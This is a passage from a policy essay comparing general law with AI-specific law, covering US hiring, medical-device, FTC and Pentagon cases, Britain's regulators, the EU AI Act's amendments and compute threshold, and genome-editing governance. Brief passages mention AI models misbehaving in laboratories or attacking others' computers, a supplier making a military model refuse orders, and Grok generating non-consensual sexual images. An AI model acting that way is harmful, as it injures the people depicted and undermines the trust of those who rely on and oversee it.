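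The Colorado law does not forbid anything that was previously legal in hiring, so it looks weak compared with Mobley's lawsuit. But it would give rejected applicants something his fellow plaintiffs lack, a notice that an automated system helped to reject them. If a system like Workday's helps to reject an applicant in Denver in 2027, the applicant should receive this notice and could attach it to a claim under the Civil Rights Act.

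### Medical software that changes after approval

American law on medical devices dates from 1976 and assumes that a device stays much the same after it goes on sale. If a manufacturer changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That is sensible for a hip implant, but a program that looks for fractures on X-rays might improve each time its maker retrains it on new images, and each retraining could require a new application.

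The FDA first approved AI programs that their makers had "locked" so that the same input always gave the same result. This kept AI within the existing rules but gave up one of its advantages, the ability to keep learning from new data after release. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency proposed that companies describe future changes in their original application and that it approve those changes along with the device.

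Congress gave this idea a clear legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" and, once the FDA approves it, make changes that follow the plan without a new application. According to FDA guidance completed in December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The maker of the fracture program might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and commit to releasing the update only if the program still finds a stated share of fractures.

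Section 515C does not mention AI or software, so a manufacturer could also use it to plan changes to an insulin pump. AI exposed an assumption in the old law, and Congress removed that assumption for all devices.

However, the plan works only for changes that a manufacturer can predict, and the device must keep its intended use. The plan would not cover a new ability discovered in a model after training. The FDA's authority also depends largely on the purpose for which a company offers its product. The health chatbot might well count as a device if its maker sold it as a source of advice on medicines. A general chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use may not, even if far more people ask it the same question.

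### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use its power over deceptive and unfair practices only when a practice meets the legal test for one or the other. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

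Some uses of this power on AI have been routine. DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle the Commission's allegations that it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether the service was as good as a human lawyer. Other uses have depended on who led the Commission. In 2024 the Commission acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership but the same statute, it withdrew its order against the company.

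In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation might be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models.

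Khan was right that officials could begin at once, because the Commission needed no new statute to demand safety documents, and the companies took the demand seriously. It is less certain that the Commission can win a case. A charge of deception is straightforward if a company broke a published promise, but if it made no promise, the Commission has to show that consumers suffered substantial harm. An AI model that misbehaves inside a laboratory or attacks another company's computers may not have harmed any consumers. The state laws on frontier models could make the Commission's job easier, because they require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and a company that ignored its own framework might have deceived the public.

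### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government can exclude suppliers that threaten the security of its systems. Congress passed one such law for the Pentagon in 2011 and a broader one in 2018, the year after the government removed software by the Russian company Kaspersky from its computers. The 2011 law covers sabotage by "an adversary", and the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

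In 2026 the Pentagon used these powers against Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which ruled differently.

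In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation under the other law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, according to The Next Web in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

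The government's worry has some basis, because an army that depends on a model would be in trouble if the supplier could make the model refuse orders. But most modern software companies can change their products after the sale, so the same reasoning could apply to an email or map supplier that objected to how the Pentagon used its product. The government could also have bought from another supplier, as customers usually do when they dislike the terms. A designation goes further because it can also stop other contractors from using the product in their government work.

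In this case, general law was applied to something its drafters probably did not have in mind, whereas its supporters usually worry that it will fail to cover something new. Congress never voted on whether an AI company may refuse to let the government use its models for surveillance. Dickinson's warning that officials with wide discretion will pursue unpopular targets was about special laws for technology, but it applies at least as well here.

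### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Britain has come closest to relying on general law as its national AI policy. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force, and regulators had to use their existing powers. The government declined to create an AI regulator or pass an AI statute for the time being.

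Applying existing laws could work quickly where a regulator had suitable powers. In October 2023 the data protection regulator warned Snapchat's owner, Snap, that it might not have properly assessed the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot, particularly for children. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024.

Elsewhere, existing powers left gaps. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with each other, search engines and pornography sites. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does not search the web may fall outside all of these categories, although it can expose a child to the same material. The government said in early 2026 that it would change the law to cover such chatbots. No regulator oversees the training of frontier models as such. The government's AI Security Institute tests these models, but it has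 depended on their developers' cooperation.

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models, then kept delaying it. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles first. In a speech on 30 November, he said that humans must always keep control of AI and promised a Cabinet committee on the subject. Three and a half years after the white paper, the prime minister and the paper's critics in Parliament seem to agree that existing regulators are not enough for the most powerful systems, but to disagree about what should come first.

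### Sorting the cases

Most of the cases belong in more than one column, because a law can cover one part of a problem and miss another.

| Case | Covered as written | Covered after amendment | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated credit decisions (EU) | Scores on which lenders rely heavily | No amendment needed | Decisions in which a person really weighs the score |
| Product liability (US) | Defects in a chatbot's design, according to one trial judge | No amendment yet | Probably the content of its answers |
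| Product liability (EU) | Disputed for software | All commercial software, from December 2026 | Easier proof of carelessness |
| Hiring (US) | Claims against the software company, so far | Notice to applicants in Colorado, from 2027 | Notice to applicants in most other states |
| Medical devices (US) | Software that stays the same | Planned changes, since 2022 | Changes nobody planned |
| Consumer protection (US) | Investigations and broken promises | No amendment yet | Risky conduct that harms no consumer and breaks no promise |
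| Government purchasing (US) | Disputed between two courts | No amendment yet | Limits on how the government may use AI |
| Existing regulators (UK) | Privacy and other fields with a suitable regulator | One-to-one chatbots, if the government keeps its promise | Training of frontier models |

The first column is longer than many supporters of AI legislation would expect. Courts did not need an amendment when they already recognised the wrong and only had to decide who was responsible for it. SCHUFA and Workday both argued that the decision belonged to their customers, and neither court excused them on that ground. But being able to sue does not guarantee a remedy. Mobley's case against Workday has gone nearly four years without a verdict, and Garcia's case ended in a settlement that left the legal questions unresolved.

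Legislatures had to act when an old law contained a definition or assumption that judges could not easily reinterpret, such as what a product is or whether a device changes. Most of the resulting amendments did not single out AI. The new EU directive covers all commercial software, section 515C covers all medical devices, and Colorado removed the term "artificial intelligence" from a law it had written for AI. The only proposal specific to AI, the AI Liability Directive, failed. For ordinary injuries and unfair decisions, the evidence therefore best supports fixing general law.

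The last column contains two kinds of gap. The first is in information, since people can't enforce their rights if they don't know that a computer rejected them or can't see the test results. A neutral rule can fix that, as Colorado's notices may show. The second is in oversight of frontier model training, because no existing regulator is responsible for it and there may be no injured person to bring a case until it is too late. These cases can't show how general law would deal with a catastrophe. Most of them exist because somebody suffered an ordinary harm, noticed it and found a law to complain under, so they probably make general law look a little better than it is.

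## How the EU's AI Act coped with a changing technology

Dickinson predicts that laws written for AI will become fixed around the technology of the day. The EU's AI Act is the best test of that prediction so far, because AI changed a great deal during its drafting. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU first amended it in July 2026.

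### A product-safety law for AI

The Act covers only AI, but the EU has used the same method for decades on toys, lifts and medical devices. A law sets broad requirements, for example that a toy must not choke a child. Private standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks its product against the requirements, sometimes with an independent inspector, and can then sell it anywhere in the EU. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this system lets lawmakers write general laws and leave the specifics of each technology to later rules.

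The Act is also neutral between kinds of AI. The 2021 draft defined AI with a list of techniques. The final Act replaced the list with a definition much like the one in Colorado's 2024 statute, covering any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers how to produce its outputs. Grady, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that this broad definition penalised techniques that pose no new risk. The Center wanted the Act to focus on uninterpretable machine learning and said that neutrality required this. In *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*, 2025), Ojanen replies that a law covering machine learning but not hand-written rules would be the opposite of neutral, because it would discriminate between technologies.

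Within AI, a system's duties depend mainly on its use:

- The Act bans a few practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
- It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI that performs a safety function in a product that already needs an outside check.
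- Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated content.
- Most other AI has almost no duties.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, let people oversee it and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure for accuracy, since one that suited a cancer scanner would not suit a program that sorts CVs. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the details. Once the EU has officially published their standards, regulators must presume that a company following them meets the requirements those standards cover.

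The company then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. It does this itself for most of the listed uses, and only biometric systems among them, such as facial recognition, may need an outside inspector.

As under American device law, the rules for the health chatbot would depend on what the Act calls its intended purpose, which the maker decides. A chatbot sold for advice on medicines would probably be high-risk, while the maker of a general one might only have to tell users that it was a machine.

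### ChatGPT and the missing purpose

A program that scores loan applications has an obvious intended purpose. ChatGPT, which people used for almost anything, had no such specific purpose. If an employer used OpenAI's model to sort CVs, the duties for hiring software would fall on the employer or on whoever had adapted the model for that use. Neither would know much about how OpenAI had trained the model or be able to retrain it.

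The European Parliament therefore wanted to impose duties on the developers of the models themselves. In November 2023, a few weeks before negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy objected. According to Ojanen, they wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that a stricter tier for some models would violate its neutrality. Industry groups made the same argument. France and Germany also had companies to protect, since Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were building such models.

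The three governments were right that the proposal was technology-specific, since it included a duty that depended on the size of a model. But their alternative assumed that regulators could deal with each use separately, although some of the risk in every use comes from the same model. Only the model's developer can test it thoroughly before thousands of other companies build on it.

Negotiators settled on a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, deliberately try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than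 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations), a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

### Two models on either side of the line

Two hypothetical models illustrate the strengths and weaknesses of the compute threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations.

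| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 5 trillion tokens |
| Initial training | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Further training before release | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Total | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Score on a hard science test, with quick answers | 80% | 60% |
| Score with long reasoning | Not offered | 80% |
| Presumed to have systemic risk | Yes | No |

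Model B catches up because its developer lets it write 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, compared with 500 for a quick answer. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a long answer takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. Answering 500 million such questions would take about 10^25 operations, none of which would count toward the threshold, because it covers only the computation used to make the model.

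So two models that are equally able to help somebody make a weapon have different duties. A less capable model can also cross the threshold while a more capable one stays below it. If Model B's developer had skipped the long reasoning and spent another 3 × 10^24 operations on training, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the model might have scored lower.

The Act has some remedies for this. The threshold creates only a presumption, which Model A's developer can try to rebut. The Commission can put Model B in the upper tier on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and can take account of test results and the number of users. It can also change the threshold without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. In California, only the legislature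 can change the threshold. However, the Commission can act on Model B only if its staff notice how good the model has become.

### Did the model rules make the Act last?

Ojanen thinks they did. Ojanen examines nine documents that mention neutrality or "future-proof" law, including the 2021 draft, the final Act, and papers from industry and civil society. Ojanen compares how their writers used those terms, then assesses the Act's definition of AI, its treatment of risk and its enforcement.

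Ojanen argues that the Act's neutral definition of AI helped because it leaves room for kinds of AI that do not exist yet. The duties for general-purpose models departed from neutrality, but they helped too, because without them the Act would have been "severely outdated". Ojanen concludes that a law's durability depends less on whether it is neutral than on whether its scope grows or shrinks as the technology changes.

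This makes durability largely a matter of scope, so even a duty that nobody could enforce would count in the Act's favour. Nine policy documents can show what people hoped the Act would do, but not how it performs. Ojanen accepts the second point and says the Act is only potentially durable until regulators enforce it.

Ojanen worries mainly about who decides what the general wording requires. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified women and 5 per cent of qualified men. Whether that gap is acceptable is a political question, but a committee at CEN or CENELEC, where industry has strong influence, may end up answering it. The company would then check its own program against the committee's answer. Dickinson's fear of capture applies here too, although here the opening for it comes from the neutral drafting he recommends. Ojanen notes that technology-specific laws at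 least force parliaments to revisit the subject.

So far the standards bodies have been more slow than powerful. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how AI companies manage quality. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

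Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see some benefit in a period of uncertainty, because companies and regulators have to try out an abstract duty to learn what it means in practice, and detailed standards that come too early could stop them from learning. They put particular hope in regulatory sandboxes. This is a reasonable argument for not rushing, but while the regulators learn, job applicants go without the protection the Act is meant to give them. Each EU country has until August 2027 to open a sandbox, and the duties for hiring software now start that December, so a country that opens its sandbox at the deadline will have only about four months to learn from it before those duties apply.

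The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel is far less hopeful than Ojanen. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) scores eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen signs of adaptability. About three quarters of the laws require somebody to collect data on their effects, but only one requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Only the Commission can start a revision of any of the eight. Schrepel concludes that the EU built "sensors without reflexes", since officials may learn that a law is failing without having to act.

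Schrepel and Ojanen both cite the late addition of rules for AI models. Ojanen argues that it made the Act more durable, while Schrepel takes it as proof that lawmakers cannot predict AI. Both can be right, because ChatGPT happened to arrive while the bill could still be changed. Had it arrived in late 2024, the EU would have needed an amending law, which Schrepel expects to take years. One of Schrepel's remedies is to keep basic principles in the statute and let officials update technical limits such as compute thresholds, which the Act already allows.

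### The first amendments

Schrepel's forecast was soon tested. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls them the first formal amendments to the Act. The process took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is quick for the EU. A deadline helped, because without the amendments many of the high-risk duties would have begun six days later.

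The Omnibus delayed those duties by sixteen months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the delays were needed because the standards and national authorities that the law relied on were slow to be put in place. That explanation does not depend on AI having changed. Software for sorting CVs, for example, was familiar in 2021, and the drafters had foreseen it.

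The delay will also have lasting effects. A company that puts a hiring program on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid significant redesigns. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A job applicant like Derek Mobley who is rejected by hiring software in Paris in 2027 will have to rely on privacy and discrimination law.

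The Omnibus also added a ban on AI that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In January 2026, users were getting Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexually explicit images, according to Eunews. EU law had dealt with such images only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that "there was perceived to be a lacuna in the law".

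The ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), less than eleven months after the scandal. But the app DeepNude was already undressing women in photographs in 2019, two years before the first draft of the Act. Lawmakers knew about the technology and did not ban it until a very large company was involved. The Commission can change the compute threshold itself, but only a new law can add a ban. That process is slower and more democratic, which matters because a ban on making images restricts expression.

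The wording shows that lawmakers had learned from ChatGPT. A seller breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce such images, or if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of a general image generator therefore cannot escape the rule by saying that it intended the product for other uses. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so companies will have to improve their filters as the technology improves, even if the rule is not amended.

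The ban leaves some cases to general law. It does not cover somebody who fakes an image by hand in ordinary editing software, and the Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely private purposes. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to create and share such fakes with any tool where this is likely to cause serious harm. Criminal law will therefore deal with many of the users, and the AI Act with the companies that supply their tools. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban is only days old, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

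Other changes move AI rules back towards ordinary product law. Makers of a factory robot with an AI safety system would have had to follow both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The Omnibus removes most of this overlap and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can lift particular duties under the Act where existing product law protects people just as well. These changes are sensible, and they partly support the case for general law, because an AI-specific statute was not the best place for every rule about AI.

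At the same time, the Act has become more specific. The Omnibus added a list of codes describing which systems an outside inspector is competent to assess, with separate entries for expert systems, programs that process text or images, generative AI, and emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". An inspector who understands credit scores may know nothing about AI agents, so the rules eventually had to name specific techniques. The Commission can update this list too.

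Amending the Act quickly has drawbacks, and *LLMs meet the AI Act* warns against a law that needs constant amendment to keep up with innovation. A company that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained no advantage over a rival that had waited, and both may now doubt the new dates.

### Enforcing the rules on models

The rules on general-purpose models kept to their original timetable. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The part of the Act that France, Germany and Italy had attacked for not being technology-neutral therefore now applies, while the technology-neutral rules on high-risk uses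 do not yet apply.

This is partly because the model rules were easier to set up. They apply to far fewer companies, one regulator enforces them, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, could stand in for the missing standards. The high-risk rules needed authorities in 27 countries and standards for many industries.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission's powers may extend to models that the public never sees. The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses only internally, unless the company needs it to provide a product or service to others or its use affects people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. Covering such models would answer part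 of Toner's complaint that product law comes too late for AI.

All this depends on a small staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, the Commission is to give its AI Office enough permanent technical experts, but the funding depends on future budget negotiations.

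## Genome editing: ethics bodies, bans and crop rules

The AI Act is too new to show how rules for a single technology work out over many years, but genome editing has a longer record. Genome editing means changing an organism's DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012 and cuts DNA so that the cell changes it while repairing the cut. Doctors use it to treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood-forming cells, and the patient's children don't inherit those changes. An edit to an embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit it. Plant breeders use the same tools on crops.

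Scientists and governments dealt with genome editing of embryos mainly through ethics bodies and bans. For crops, the United States used existing statutes, while the European Union used a special law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs).

### The first edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had recruited couples in which the man had the virus, although clinics already had safe ways to stop such fathers from passing it on. Chinese rules barred men with HIV from fertility treatment, so other men took the blood tests in their place. He also forged the approval of an ethics committee. A third edited child was born in 2019.

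China's health ministry had barred clinics since 2003 from manipulating the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy. But those rules carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors used Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which punishes people who practise medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

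The offence fitted because he was not a doctor, and would have fitted badly if a licensed fertility specialist had done all the work. The maximum sentence is also three years unless the patient suffers serious harm or dies, and nobody had shown that the twins were ill. General law could therefore punish him, but for something close to a technicality.

China then created a specific crime. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal can go to prison for up to three years, or for three to seven years in especially serious cases. The crime doesn't depend on whether the offender is a doctor or whether the child is healthy. The legislature took just over two years from the announcement, and the act was simple to define because an embryo is either implanted or not.

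### What the WHO committee recommended

In December 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee of 18 experts to advise on the governance of human genome editing. According to WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), its remit ranged from governance within a single hospital to governance worldwide, and covered treatments for existing patients as well as embryos. A separate commission, organised by the American academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society, was responsible for safety and effectiveness.

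The committee's work quickly led to two measures. In July 2019, on its advice, WHO's Director-General asked regulators in all countries not to approve any clinical use of embryo editing. A month later, WHO launched a public registry of clinical trials that use genome editing, drawing on databases it already ran.

A registry is of limited use against someone who wants to hide. He Jiankui entered his trial in China's own registry only in November 2018, long after the pregnancy had begun. A journalist found it there, and the story broke earlier than he had planned. The committee also worried about clinics that sold unproven stem cell treatments and had registered them as trials to make them look official. It therefore wanted proof of ethics approval before registration, a small expert group to flag suspicious trials, and a second registry for laboratory research on embryos.

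Several scientists abroad had known about the Chinese experiment but alerted nobody who could stop it. The committee recommended a confidential way to report suspected wrongdoing, with protection for those who use it. WHO would receive the reports at first and pass them to whichever regulator, university or funder could investigate.

The committee considered a permanent international body for genome editing and compared three models: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, UNESCO's work on ethics, and an OECD working party on biotechnology and nanotechnology. Each would have cost far more than governments were then spending on the subject. The committee concluded that no one body could have sole responsibility. It preferred that existing institutions handle supervision, and asked the WHO teams that help countries strengthen their medicines regulators to take on genome editing.

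It also repeatedly found that genome editing was too narrow a scope for its proposals. It thought a channel for reporting misconduct should cover emerging technologies in general, since the barriers to speaking up are much the same in every field. It asked the UN Secretary-General to create a working group across UN agencies on "frontier technologies", including genome editing. The companion WHO framework starts from good practice for emerging technologies, much as the OECD's later framework does, and notes that some of the necessary structures already exist.

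So a committee created for one technology recommended general institutions for most of the work and kept only a few jobs, such as the registry, specific to genome editing. It twice warned against giving WHO tasks without funds, and it admitted that few people wanted new mechanisms. Its preference therefore reflects what governments would pay for at least as much as what would work best.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British institute, praised much in these recommendations, including the registry and the reporting system, but was less impressed by the framework, which it called "less a framework than a delicatessen of useful heuristics".

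### A Russian proposal and two calls for a moratorium

In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, said he wanted to implant edited embryos too. He later proposed to help couples in which both partners were deaf because of the same faulty gene. After the Director-General's statement, the Russian health ministry said it would not approve the work, citing existing restrictions on fertility treatment.

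The WHO committee took this as proof that regulators had listened. That is plausible, but the ministry already had rules to rely on, and it could refuse only because Rebrikov had announced his plan in advance, whereas He Jiankui had not asked any regulator for approval.

Eighteen scientists from seven countries, including two pioneers of CRISPR, wanted a firmer commitment, and in March 2019 they called for governments to ban clinical use for a fixed period. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year moratorium. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the three organizations expected the necessary research to take "much more than a decade". They also warned that enhancing the children of a privileged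 few could create a new branch of human evolution.

The main technical reason for waiting is a problem called mosaicism. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, or edits them differently. A laboratory can safely remove only a few cells for testing before implantation. Suppose an embryo has 100 cells and 10 of them carry a harmful error. A test of five randomly chosen cells would miss the error more than half the time, and the error could then pass to the child and the child's descendants. Newer versions of CRISPR make fewer mistakes, but checking for them is still difficult.

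Waiting also does few people much harm. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. Editing adds a benefit only if every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis cited by Undark estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. A 2020 report by the safety commission estimated that there are up to 200 such couples in India for one blood disorder, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. The burden of a moratorium would therefore fall mainly on Africans, who had little say in the proposals.

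Opponents think a moratorium would stop the research that could settle the matter. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who worked on embryo editing in Oregon, told Undark that a company could probably overcome mosaicism for particular diseases within a few years. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises one of the start-ups, thought in 2025 that the technology might be ready for patients in three to five years. A voluntary moratorium also restrains mostly those who would have behaved well anyway. The delay helps only if people use the time, and Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University and welcomes the delay, sees scientists losing interest in the debate it was supposed to allow.

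### The start-ups

For several years almost nobody tried to turn embryo editing into a business. In August 2025, a company called Manhattan Project became the first to announce plans to do so, according to NPR (2025). Three other companies have attracted attention since.

| Company | Aim | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics (first called Manhattan Project) | Prevent inherited disease by editing embryos | Closed by March 2026 |
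| Bootstrap Bio | Prevent disease, and eventually raise intelligence | Stopped work in late 2025 |
| Preventive | Find out whether embryo editing can be safe | Still pursuing it in May 2026 |
| Origin Genomics | Correct genes that cause severe inherited disease | Testing its technology in cells in September 2026 |

No regulator closed the first two start-ups. They closed because of a lack of money and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) describes the two that remain. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) covers the laboratory work at Origin, which Cathy Tie, the founder of Manhattan Genomics, started in March.

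The surviving companies have taken different approaches to the law. Origin promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethics review. Preventive was considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Undark cites. Before it closed, Bootstrap Bio had talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical trials. The WHO committee anticipated such moves and recommended that research take place only in countries with laws and oversight for it, but WHO cannot stop a country from letting a company in.

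### A ban inside a budget

More than 40 countries had banned heritable editing outright by 2019, according to *What Rider?*, an article on Biopolitical Times, the blog of the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes the practice. The United States has never passed such a ban and has relied since fiscal 2016 on a clause of about 100 words in the annual spending bill that funds the FDA.

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply to the FDA, and the trial may start 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The version of the clause in the U.S. Congress spending bill for fiscal 2027 forbids the agency to acknowledge any application for research in which someone creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". It also treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never begin. A company that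 went ahead anyway would be illegally testing an unapproved product.

This ban is strong but insecure, because it lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it from the draft bill, and the full committee restored it about two weeks later by voice vote (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019). The House passed the fiscal 2027 bill on 4 June 2026 (Heller, *House OKs Agriculture spending bill with 'modest' cuts*, 2026). Manhattan Genomics had said it was campaigning to change the clause.

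The clause is also crude, since the FDA reads it as covering mitochondrial donation as well as embryo editing. In mitochondrial donation, doctors replace the small amount of DNA that a mother would pass on outside the cell's nucleus, so that her child does not inherit certain fatal diseases. Britain allows this. Its fertility regulator, which has licensed clinics since 1991, approves each case under regulations that Parliament passed in 2015, and by 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births. British law still forbids implanting an embryo with edited nuclear DNA. Britain, with a standing regulator for fertility treatment, could thus permit one technique and ban the other, while Congress blocked both with the same clause.

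Some bans have lasted because they prohibit a result rather than a particular tool. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids interventions in the human genome that aim to change the genome of descendants. This wording covers CRISPR, even though the treaty predates its use in genome editing. The treaty binds only the countries that have ratified it, which China, Britain and the United States have not.

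### What the ethics bodies changed, and what the law changed

Ethics bodies had condemned premature embryo editing before 2018, but this did not stop He Jiankui. Their main achievement came afterwards, when they gave regulators a position to adopt, as the Russian ministry did, and made it harder for a scientist to claim that opinion was divided. They may also have encouraged private restrictions. The Broad Institute, which holds important CRISPR patents, told Undark that its licences prohibit heritable human editing. However, universities and other nonprofit bodies need no licence for internal research, and the WHO committee pointed out that patents apply only in the countries that grant them.

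Binding law had more direct effects. It put a scientist in prison and kept any American trial from starting. The clause probably also made it harder to raise money, since a company cannot sell a treatment that the FDA is forbidden to consider. Nobody has announced another edited baby since 2019, but that is partly because the technique is still unreliable and few couples need it. The best test of the ethics bodies and the bans would be a safe technique with many willing customers, which does not exist yet.

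### Two ways to regulate an edited plant

American policy on crops began in 1986, when the White House chose to regulate genetically engineered products under existing statutes instead of seeking new legislation. The Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology made the Department of Agriculture responsible for plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides, and the FDA for food. The theory was that risk depends on the product, not on how it is made.

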